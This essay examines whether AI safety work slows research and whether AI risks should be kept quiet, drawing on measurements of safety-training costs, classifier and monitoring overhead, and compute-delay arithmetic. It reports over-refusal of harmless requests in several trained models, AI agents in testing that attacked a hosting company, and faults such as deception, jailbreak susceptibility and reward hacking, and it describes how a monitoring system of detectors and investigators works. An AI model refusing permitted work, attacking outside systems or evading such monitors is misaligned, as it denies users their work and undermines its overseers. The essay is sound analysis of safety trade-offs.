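# Whether AI safety work slows research, and whether AI risks should be kept quiet

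## The two objections and what they claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research and engineering that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. These harms range from a chatbot helping someone build a weapon to a future system acting against its developers' wishes and resisting shutdown. Safety work covers research, training, testing, monitoring and security.

For years, people have raised two objections to AI safety, many of them from inside the AI field. The first is that safety work takes up staff, computing power and time, which slows research and puts whoever does it at a disadvantage. The second is that talking publicly about danger puts the field's funding, freedom and reputation at risk, so people should keep their worries private. Neither objection depends on the other. A researcher could think safety work takes few resources and still not want it publicized,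 or could welcome a public debate and consider most safety tests a waste of time.

### Yampolskiy's catalogue

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts about three dozen objections to worrying about AI into six groups. Four of them cover priorities (advanced AI is too far off, other problems matter more), technical objections (a machine can always be turned off), the feasibility of safety research, and the ethics of letting smarter beings take over. The other two are a miscellaneous group and "Biased Objections", which is Yampolskiy's label. "Keep it Quiet" and "Safety Work just Creates an Overhead Slowing Down Research" are both in the biased group, along with the complaint that safety researchers do not write code and the wish not to think about the subject.

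Each entry is three sentences long. Under "Keep it Quiet", Yampolskiy reports the suggestion that raising concerns may endanger research funding and lead to government regulation. Its proponents would rather avoid public discussion of the risks and of what advanced AI may be able to do, which they think could bring on another AI "winter", a period when funding and interest collapse after disappointed expectations. Yampolskiy adds that some people worry about the field's reputation, but he offers no reply to the objection.

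He had encountered this attitude himself after he and Federico Pistono published a 2016 paper on how somebody might deliberately build a malevolent AI. Senior researchers got in touch to say they feared the paper's effect on the development and funding of AI research.

The overhead entry describes developers who fear that building safety into their research will make their projects less competitive, because groups that ignore the risk will reach human-level AI faster and more cheaply. Yampolskiy responds to this one by comparing the developers to software companies that sacrifice security to cut costs and be first to market. This is a fair criticism of their motive, but it doesn't refute their argument. If anything, it confirms that the commercial pressure is real. He admits in his conclusion that he did not rebut every objection in depth, so the omission is not an oversight, but both objections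 still need an answer.

### Why bias does not settle the matter

Yampolskiy does not define a biased objection, but earlier in his survey he explains what he means. He says that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. They "reasonably fear", he writes, that a first concession could lead to a significant "safety overhead", slower progress or even a ban. The word "reasonably" implies that their fear can be well founded even though it serves their interests.

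The truth of an argument's premises and conclusion does not depend on who states them. If a safety test takes six weeks, it takes six weeks whether a chief executive or a campaigner reports the figure. Logicians call inferring a fault in the argument from a fault in the speaker an *ad hominem*. The survey's own comparison with the tobacco industry shows the difference between distrusting a speaker and disproving a claim. The companies' financial interest gave the public good reason to distrust their assurances that cigarettes were safe, but studies of smokers were needed to show that the assurances were false.

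Bias matters more when readers have to take someone's word for a claim. An outsider cannot easily check how many engineers a company assigned to testing, or how much computing power its safeguards use. Both a company that opposes a testing law and one that wants to look responsible have a reason to overstate these figures, so it makes sense to ask for the records.

Anyone who counts motives against one side has to count them against the other as well. Yampolskiy acknowledges that he, as a safety researcher, would benefit if his field flourished. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer successor to his survey, sorts objections by the kind of mistaken thinking involved and is more cautious about motives. In the introduction, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy still promise to bring out what drives the critics, but later they write that they cannot in good faith say whether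 any sceptic has a hidden agenda, and they invite readers to ask the question about both sides. When a critic describes the movement for beneficial AI as a plot by the American financial elite, they rightly call this an attack on character. By the same standard, it is an attack on character to dismiss a developer's complaint about overhead because of the developer's motives.

### The overhead argument in premises

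Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety work uses staff, computing and time.
2. Using them in this way lowers the speed at which a developer makes progress.
3. A developer who pays this cost falls behind rivals who do not.
4. Slower progress is worse than faster progress.

*Conclusion:* developers should do as little safety work as they can.

Hardly anyone disputes that safety work uses resources, but this does not show that it slows a company down, because work that makes a company faster uses resources too. Debugging takes programmers' time away from new features, yet few companies believe they would move faster without it. Some safety work may resemble debugging and some may resemble paperwork, and the only way to find out which is to measure its effect on speed.

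Whether a careful developer falls behind depends on its rivals. If a law requires every company to run the same tests, none falls behind the others, though all may progress more slowly. A company that loses its lead is worse off, but another may take over the lead while the field as a whole moves about as fast as before. To argue that slower is worse for the world, one has to show that the field also slows down and that the delayed benefits outweigh the avoided harms.

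A larger gap is that the four premises describe only the overhead of safety work. The conclusion also requires that the harm this work prevents be smaller than the overhead, and people who raise the objection often leave that premise unstated.

One can also accept that careful developers fall behind and still conclude that they should stay careful. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy concede that safety and innovation are in tension, and that the party which sacrifices safety will probably make more progress in a race, but they answer that no benefit could outweigh humanity's survival. Someone who agrees with them and fears that the careless will win has a reason to want rules that bind all developers, rather than less care from the careful ones.

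### How developers build a language model, and where safety work enters

Much of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a text. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values.

The first stage is *pretraining*, in which the developer runs a huge amount of text from websites, books and computer code through the network. At every step, the network predicts the next piece of text, and the training program measures the error and shifts the network's adjustable values slightly to make the correct piece more likely. After many repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including dangerous text such as a recipe for poison. Safety work can begin at this stage, with staff removing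 dangerous material from the training text.

The developer then trains the model on *examples*. People write or select sample requests with good answers, and the same process of prediction and correction makes the model more likely to answer that way. Some of the examples show it declining to help with a crime. If these are badly chosen, the model learns to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault called over-refusal.

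In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts at a task and receives a score for each. The score may come from people who compare answers, from another model trained to predict those people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can use the scores to make a model safer, by marking down an answer that deceives the user or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that goes beyond its instructions.

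The next stages are *testing and release*. Staff and outside experts measure the model's capability, meaning how well it performs tasks, and look for dangerous abilities and for tricks that defeat its training. If they find a serious problem, the developer may retrain the model, restrict access to it or postpone the launch. After release, filters can screen requests and answers, while security staff guard the model against theft. Developers do not always follow this order, since they also test during training and return to earlier stages when a test goes badly.

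### What "slow" can mean

The word "slow" covers several different effects of these stages. Training a model to refuse requests can make it less capable. Human raters, test runs and filters take resources from other research, even when they don't make the model less capable. A long round of testing delays a model's release, though the model may be as capable as it would have been without the wait.

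Earlier writers have drawn these distinctions. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* distinguishes between lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and the time before a pretrained model is ready for use. ("Alignment" means getting a system to pursue the aims people intend for it.) Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, similarly separates performance, cost and date, and defines performance by comparison with competing systems. By that definition, a model can become less competitive simply because a rival improves.

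Usage is loose, however. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site for people interested in AI risk, uses "alignment tax" and "safety tax" for any of these extra burdens. It is clearer to call the total the *safety overhead* and to keep *safety tax* for the measured loss of ability from safety training. The entry also describes the two ends of the scale. With no tax, a developer loses no performance by making a system safe and has no reason to deploy an unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all of its performance. Real methods can fall anywhere between, and a method that barely reduces ability may still require a lot of staff.

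The claim that safety work slows research can also mean a delay at one developer or across the whole field. A delay at one developer is a competitive problem for that developer, while a delay across the field postpones benefits and dangers for everyone. Evidence of one kind of delay is weak evidence of the other.

The looseness affects what surveys can show. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements, including that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time". Only 17% agreed, and the average answer was 2.17 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5. Industry respondents might be expected to feel the burden most, but they disagreed more strongly than academics, averaging 1.86 against 2.29. However, fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry. Only about one in ten of those invited replied,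 and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The statement also combines two claims, so a respondent who thinks safety work slows progress but is well worth the time has no good way to answer. The result suggests that outright hostility to safety work is uncommon among experts of this kind, but it doesn't measure how much safety work slows research.

### The argument for keeping quiet

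Field drew the nine statements from the objections that came up most in 42 interviews with AI researchers. None of them recommends silence, though people who favour silence are perhaps not the likeliest to say so in an interview. The argument has this shape:

1. Public warnings about AI frighten the public and the people who fund research.
2. Frightened funders and voters bring about budget cuts and restrictive rules.
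3. The cuts and rules harm the field more than silence would.

*Conclusion:* people who worry about AI should not say so in public.

The claims about fear and its consequences are predictions that can be tested against the history of funding and regulation. The comparison with silence is harder to establish, because silence can lead to accidents that a warning might have prevented, and to a loss of trust if the public later learns what researchers knew. People can also dispute whether the effect on "the field" is the right measure, since the field is not the public. A citizen who thinks some AI research is reckless may see restrictive rules as the whole purpose of a warning.

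Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer this argument at more length than the 2021 survey did. They discuss a writer who wants AI experts to play down artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to calm the public. They object that experts already consider the risk serious and that the strategy is likely to backfire. If people hear only about benefits, they argue, the first grave accident will look like a catastrophe and damage trust well beyond the company responsible. They also maintain that hiding problems reduces funding in the long run and worsens public opinion. They cite nuclear power as a precedent, because they believe it lost much of its promise and reputation when its developers neglected the risks early on.

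This forecast is plausible, but little measurement supports it. An advocate of silence could instead read the nuclear case as one in which public fear held back a useful technology. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy recommend "transparency within reason", and they accept limits because releasing private data, or AI systems that are open to misuse, can itself create risk.

That exception shows how much the word "quiet" has to carry. People may want silence about any of these:

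- **Risks:** the opinion that AI could cause serious harm, which is what the senior researchers of 2016 wanted to hear less of.
- **Capabilities:** what present or future systems can do. Boasts belong here as much as warnings, and an AI winter follows from disappointed hopes, so a researcher who dreads one has at least as much reason to discourage hype as to discourage alarm.
- **Dangerous details:** information that would help someone do harm, such as a working method for defeating a model's safeguards.
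- **Incidents:** failures, break-ins and near misses that have already happened.

The reasons for keeping quiet about one of these rarely apply to the others. A company can withhold the details of a working attack until it has fixed the weakness and still announce that the attack happened. It also matters who the information is kept from, because a developer may fully inform a regulator without telling the press.

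## What safety training costs in model performance

The second premise of the overhead argument is that safety work slows a developer's progress. Safety training could do this directly, by making the model worse at the tasks people want it for. Researchers check for this by giving a model the same tests before and after the training.

### The formula

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the loss precisely. Suppose a tester draws harmless tasks at random from a fixed collection, such as mathematics and coding problems, and scores the model's answers. Call the model's expected score *J*. The safety tax is then:

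*T* = max(0, *J* before safety training − *J* after it)

If the expected score falls from 63 to 56, the tax is 7. If it rises from 46 to 47, the tax is zero, because gains count as zero in the formula.

The measured tax depends on which tasks are tested. A model that gets better at mathematics and worse at coding may show no tax on average but a sizeable one on coding alone. The formula also compares a model only with its own earlier version, so a rival's release doesn't affect the result, as it would under Kokotajlo's measure of performance. A mathematics test cannot detect that a model has begun to refuse harmless questions about medicines or door locks, so that requires a separate test.

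### Early findings

In 2022, OpenAI researchers led by Long Ouyang described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they had trained on human ratings to follow instructions. It did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original kind of pretraining text into the new training made most of the losses much smaller but did not remove all of them.

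Anthropic had a more encouraging result the same year. Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained models of many sizes to be helpful and harmless. The small ones lost a good deal of ability, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network) did as well as before or better. This suggested that the loss might disappear as models grew. But both teams also trained for helpfulness, which made the models more useful as products, so a gain from that training could have hidden a loss from the rest.

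### The 2025 experiment on reasoning models

The question came up again with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained each of three publicly downloadable reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. The models had 32 billion parameters each and were all built on the same Qwen base model.

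They did this with two sets of examples. They made the first, DirectRefusal, themselves, and every example in it contains the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The second was a sample from SafeChain, an existing collection in which the refusal comes after several paragraphs of reasoning about the request.

To measure ability, they used 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME24), multiple-choice science questions at graduate level (GPQA) and 500 further mathematics problems (MATH500). To measure safety, they asked 1,000 harmful questions and had another model count the harmful answers. The results for their main model, s1.1-32B, were as follows, in percent:

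| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it halved the model's accuracy, a drop of 30.91 points. Accuracy fell below the base model's, so ten minutes of safety training on eight chips erased all the gains from reasoning training. Five rounds of training on one-line thoughts probably taught the model to stop working problems out. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points, but the resulting model gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the base model.

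The table also shows that reasoning training reduced safety, raising the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. The safety training that later lowered performance was therefore partly repairing damage from this earlier capability training.

Huang and colleagues report only GPQA accuracy for the other two models. Both lost about 15 points when trained on short refusals, and less when trained on reasoned refusals. With reasoned refusals, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only one point, from 55.56% to 54.55%, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points, from 49.49% to 41.41%, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

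Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but three models with a common ancestor and two small sets of refusals are limited evidence for so broad a conclusion. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning, which they did not try, might give different results. The researchers who built SafeChain had also reported that it improved reasoning on some tests.

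### Training on the model's own words

SafeChain's worked refusals came from a larger DeepSeek model, so they probably resembled the smaller DeepSeek model's own writing. Huang and colleagues guessed that training on familiar text harms performance less, which would explain the smaller model's small loss.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, based a method called DGR on this guess. Before the safety training, they show the target model each sample refusal and ask it to restate the reasoning and the answer in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or comments on the instructions, a filter restores the original text. They then run the safety training as usual.

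s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, averaged 57.8% accuracy over four tests before safety training. Training on plain short refusals cut this to 18.5%, while training on rewritten ones cut it to 48.7%, so rewriting prevented about three-quarters of the loss. The average safety score was slightly lower with the rewritten set, at 96.3% against 99.5%. On the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the plain set and to 60.1% with the rewritten one. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, a set that already contained careful reasoning, raising accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

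Xie and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar text was the cause. As they added more plain examples, the model's answers drifted further from those of the original model, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then held the total at 600 examples and increased the rewritten share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include training on 600 plain examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second, so individual runs may vary a good deal. Still, a gain of 37 points is hard to attribute to chance. Style may not be the whole explanation, since rewriting a one-line thought may also change its length and make the examples more varied.

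In another trial, the model was frozen and only a small set of added parameters was trained. With rewritten refusals, the safety score was 98.7% and accuracy reached 59.2%, above the starting point, so the training caused no loss of accuracy. With plain refusals, the same training left all three refusal scores exactly where they had started. That result is odd, and the run should be repeated before anyone relies on the comparison.

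### Removing the conflict between safety and reasoning

Sun and colleagues change the training procedure instead of the examples. They first train a model on 100 example refusals with the reasoning written out, then switch to reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The language model GPT-4o scores the responses to harmful requests on whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the response contains anything harmful, whether the answer matches the reasoning, and whether the refusal includes useful advice.

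Their main device for avoiding the tax uses *gradients*. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that tells the training program which small changes would improve a score fastest. The program calculates one gradient for safety and another for reasoning. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. If the total is negative, the safety step would hurt reasoning, and the program corrects it:

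corrected safety step = *s* − [(*s* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)] *r*

Here *s* is the safety gradient, *r* is the reasoning gradient, and the dot stands for multiplying and adding up.

For example, a model with only two parameters might have *s* = (1, −1) and *r* = (0, 1). The safety step would increase the first parameter and decrease the second, but reasoning improves when the second increases. The total is 1 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, so the two steps conflict. Since *r* · *r* = 1, the corrected step is (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0). This step still increases the first parameter, which does not affect reasoning, but no longer decreases the second. The program then adds the reasoning step, and with equal weights the model moves by a multiple of (1, 1).

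The correction can also weaken the safety training. In this example, it shrinks the safety step from a length of about 1.41 to 1. If the safety gradient had been (0, −1), directly opposed to reasoning, the corrected step would have been (0, 0) and the model would have learned nothing about safety from it. To avoid this, Sun and colleagues calculate the reasoning gradient from the practice problems that conflict least with safety. But this leaves out the problems most at risk from safety training, which the calculation is meant to protect.

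The guarantee is also only *first-order*, meaning it holds for steps so small that the score changes along a straight line. Real steps are larger, and the score can curve downward over them. Suppose the reasoning score is *y* − *x*²/2, where *x* and *y* are the two parameters and both start at zero. The reasoning gradient there is (0, 1), as before, so a step in the direction (1, 0) has no first-order effect on the score. But a step of length 0.1 in that direction lowers the score by 0.005. Sun and colleagues show that the total drop in the score cannot exceed *L*/2 times the sum of the squared step lengths, where *L* is an upper limit on how sharply the score curves. In the example *L* is 1, so a hundred steps of length 0.1 could lower the score by up to 0.5. Halving the step length would halve that limit, even if training took twice as many steps.

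The proof also does not cover tasks missing from the practice problems, or the 100 worked refusals that come first. On the 7-billion-parameter model, those refusals alone lowered the average score on five ability tests from 65.50 to 63.93.

The results for three DeepSeek models were nevertheless good. The table shows each model's average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and the percentage of 250 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) that it resisted.

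| Parameters | Ability before | Ability after | Jailbreaks resisted before | Jailbreaks resisted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | 56.0 | 98.0 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 53.2 | 98.4 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 56.0 | 100.0 |

Sun and colleagues say that they effectively eliminate the tax. On average they nearly do, but some scores still fell. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.76% to 33.73% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, solving ten fewer of the 166 problems. The 14-billion-parameter model lost three points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also trained DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, and it fell from 86.63% to 85.29% on MMLU.

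The gradient correction accounts for only part of the benefit. When Sun and colleagues left it out for the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 93.06% to 90.60%, but the coding score dropped only from 33.73% to 32.53%, or two problems. Leaving out the ordinary practice problems as well lowered the coding score to 30.13%, so the older method of mixing in ordinary material helped coding more than the new correction did.

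Other methods in the same comparison also did far less damage than Huang's short refusals. STAR-1 and a standard form of reinforcement learning each lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average ability by four points. Xie and colleagues found a 17-point drop with STAR-1 on a model of similar size. The tests differed, but a gap that wide suggests that the loss depends heavily on the model and on how hard the developer trains it.

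### Fixes found by automated researchers

People devised the methods described so far. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner instead used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, five agents looked for a training method that would reduce it in an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip.

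A separate program tested every trained model on 300 knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. It disqualified a method if the model's score on any of the three tests was clearly below the original model's, allowing for sampling error. The winning method for each fault passed. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten faults, and mathematics scores did so for seven. However, the model trained to stop reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring rule) scored ten points lower in mathematics than the original.

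Instruction-following fell for all ten faults, and for five of them the loss was between 9.5 and 12.0 points. The methods still passed because, with so few questions, the check can detect only losses larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged. Any one of these losses could be noise, but if chance decided the direction each time, all ten would be falls only about once in a thousand tries. The tests share their questions, and some share a starting model, so the true odds are less extreme, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation.

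In describing their winning fix for deception, the agents warned that a model trained to ignore pressure added to a question may learn to ignore anything added to it, including a request for a particular format. They included extra examples to prevent this, but instruction-following still fell, plausibly for this reason.

In 63% of their 1,601 methods, the agents also tried to prevent lost ability, either by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour or by mixing in ordinary instruction data. OpenAI had similarly mixed in pretraining text in 2022.

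### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal with questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a computer process. Sun and colleagues used three sets of these questions to compare several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. The safety score is the average of the scores on two tests.

| Version | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|
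| Before safety training | 4.67 | 51.68 |
| SafeChain | 2.00 | 59.32 |
| STAR-1 | 35.00 | 94.26 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.67 | 97.05 |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.67 | 98.99 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.33 | 96.05 |

Their own method made the model refuse almost half of the harmless requests. When they added harmless requests to the training and rewarded the model for answering them, these refusals fell by more than half and the safety score dropped by only three points. The model still refused harmless requests nearly five times as often as it had before safety training.

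This complicates the paper's claim about the tax. The safety scores reported with its main ability results match those of the version *without* harmless examples, so the model that kept nearly all its ability seems to be the one that refused almost half of the harmless requests.

Xie and colleagues found that harmless examples made a similar difference. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered all the harmless requests in XSTest, a widely used test. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it answered only about half. After training on R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests with normal answers, it answered 81.2%. When it was trained instead on only ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful, it answered 43.8%. Those ten examples also raised its average safety score from 38.3% to 88.4%, so making a model refuse is much easier than making it refuse only harmful requests.

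It is sometimes unclear which questions are harmful. Huang and colleagues give the example of a request for the Spanish equivalent of a common swear word. They count answering it as a safety failure and refusing it as a success, though many language teachers would answer it. A test that labels such questions harmful counts some over-refusals as safe behavior.

Automated researchers run into the same problem when safety is their only objective. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to remove ten faults at once, with a score of 100 for removing them all completely. The best model reached 48.02 but was disqualified for refusing too many harmless requests. The best model to pass scored 21.61. Over-refusal figured in 69 of the 73 disqualifications, and in 84 of 90 with a 72-billion-parameter model. A developer who won't accept more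 refusals may therefore have to accept less safety, and the tax formula doesn't count either loss.

### How far the results apply to frontier developers

Outsiders cannot calculate how much safety training lowers a commercial model's performance unless the company also releases the version from before that training. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller open models.

The largest losses probably aren't typical of these companies. Huang and colleagues trained finished reasoning models for a few minutes on nothing but refusals. DeepSeek, by contrast, reports that the last stage of R1's training used reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. A company that tests its models before release would notice if accuracy had halved, and it would have several ways to fix the problem. When Sun and colleagues mixed safety training with ordinary problems,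 average ability changed by less than two points in either direction. A more sensible guess for a well-run developer is a loss of a few points or less on mathematics and general knowledge, with larger losses possible in coding and in following detailed instructions.

Only one of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 used a model that its developer does not offer for download. Chen and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 create training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a test covering ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. It was trained on only about 2,400 examples, and the rules excluded any version that refused more harmless requests. This suggests a little well-chosen training can make a strong model much safer without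 extra refusals. But the published comparison covers only safety scores, so it doesn't show whether the model got worse at coding or mathematics.

Over-refusal is more likely than the large drops in accuracy to carry over to frontier models. It appeared in models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, under both supervised training and reinforcement learning. The incentive is also the same at any size, because if training rewards refusals and doesn't penalise unnecessary ones, refusing more is an easy way to score well. Over-refusal makes the product worse for customers, but it slows a developer's research only to the extent that its own staff use the version that over-refuses.

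## What safeguards, testing and pauses cost in computing and time

Much of the overhead of safety work is computing, staff time and delay, which capability tests don't measure. When a developer pauses a training run to fix something, everything that depends on the run is delayed too.

### Filters on requests and answers

Anthropic protects Claude with classifiers, which are separate models that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Checking this traffic adds to the computing needed for *inference*, which means running a trained model to produce output. *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that surveys how AI companies screen their traffic, gives Anthropic's figures for the original Constitutional Classifiers and their successor.

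| Version | Extra computing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 23.7% on top of inference | 0.38 percentage points more than before |
| 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% of harmless requests |

Out of 10,000 requests, Claude would refuse about 38 more with the older system than without it, while the newer system would refuse about five harmless ones. These refusal figures don't measure quite the same thing, and Anthropic took the newer ones from traffic to two different models. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. But the fall in extra computing from 23.7% to about 1% is too large for such differences to explain.

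Developers can reduce the computing that screening requires with a *cascade*, in which a light classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier classifier. If the light classifier adds 0.5% to the computing for every exchange, and the heavy one adds 25% for the 2% that are flagged, the average overhead is 0.5% + 0.02 × 25% = 1%. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement and sometimes runs its slower safety model in the background so that users don't have to wait.

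Developers can also reduce refusals of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes preliminary experiments in which the developers looked for harmless subjects that an earlier classifier blocked too often, added them to its list of permitted subjects and retrained it. Including harmless examples in safety training reduced over-refusal in a similar way.

These filters use most of their computing power when customers use the model. This slows research only if the developer would otherwise have used the same chips for research.

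### Monitoring models in training

Monitoring can require far more resources. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

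OpenAI estimates that safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors, though the overhead varies widely between workloads. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, omits the limit to monitored inference, which makes the figure sound like a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. Still, much of the overhead falls on research, because a model's attempts during reinforcement learning are inference.

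### Converting computing into days

A percentage of computing doesn't directly tell a developer how far behind it will fall. Suppose the computing available for its largest training run multiplies by *g* every year, and it diverts a constant share *s* to safety work. It trains with only 1 − *s* of the computing it could have used. To make up the difference, its computing has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which takes:

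delay in days = 365 × ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, a share of 1% causes a delay of about 2.3 days, and a share of 20% about 51 days. The table shows how much the delay depends on the growth rate.

| Yearly growth in computing | 1% diverted | 5% diverted | 20% diverted |
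|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.3 days | 27 days | 118 days |
| 5-fold | 2.3 days | 12 days | 51 days |
| 10-fold | 1.6 days | 8 days | 35 days |

Diverting a fixed share of computing to safety work causes a delay that does not grow over time. If two developers' computing grows fivefold every year and one diverts 20% of it, that developer always has 80% of its rival's training computing and reaches each level 51 days later. It would lose a fifth of every year, or 73 days, and fall further behind each time only if the overhead reduced its rate of growth.

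OpenAI's monitoring overhead would cause a lag of less than 51 days. If all of a developer's research computing went to monitored inference, adding 20% for monitoring would make monitoring one-sixth of the new total, and the lag would be about 41 days. If only a quarter of the research computing needed monitoring, the lag would be about 11 days.

The lag stays constant only if the share of computing used for safety stays constant. If a developer raises that share from 1% to 20% over a year, its training computing grows about fourfold that year instead of fivefold. Fivefold growth resumes only once the share stops rising.

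The formula also assumes that the developer can buy chips at the same rate however much it spends on safety. This fails if late products bring in less money for chips, or if safety work takes people away from inventing better training methods. Suppose progress were proportional to the effort spent on such methods, and a developer moved a fifth of that effort to safety. Each year's worth of progress would then take 1.25 years, so the developer would be 91 days behind after the first year's worth and 182 days behind after the second. Research progress is rarely proportional to staff, but this kind of delay does accumulate.

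The same problem arises when AI models help build their successors, because a delay to one model can slow work on the next. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed help from AI was much of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. For such a company, the one-off lag probably understates the total delay.

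Better methods can also shorten the lag. If they triple what each unit of computing achieves every year, fivefold growth in computing has the effect of fifteenfold growth, and diverting 20% of computing causes a delay of about 30 days.

### Safety's share of papers, staff and computing

The formula needs a value for *s*, but public estimates are poor. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. That count is old, and papers are a weak guide to spending because companies leave much of their work unpublished and one paper may need a thousand times as much computing as another.

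The best-known figure for computing pledged to AI safety comes from 2023, when OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team never received it. Even if it had, that amount would have become a much smaller share of OpenAI's total computing as the company acquired more chips.

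In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says only that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, including public information and advocating regulation. He gives no number, and even a number would not give us *s*, because these efforts include more than safety work.

In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, which took priority over research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The product teams stopped work on most new features, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

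In the autumn, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. In November it was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These moves probably slow research more than the April move of product engineers, who mostly build features around a finished model. The numbers don't show safety's total share of staff, since they leave out everyone already doing safety work.

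### Testing before release

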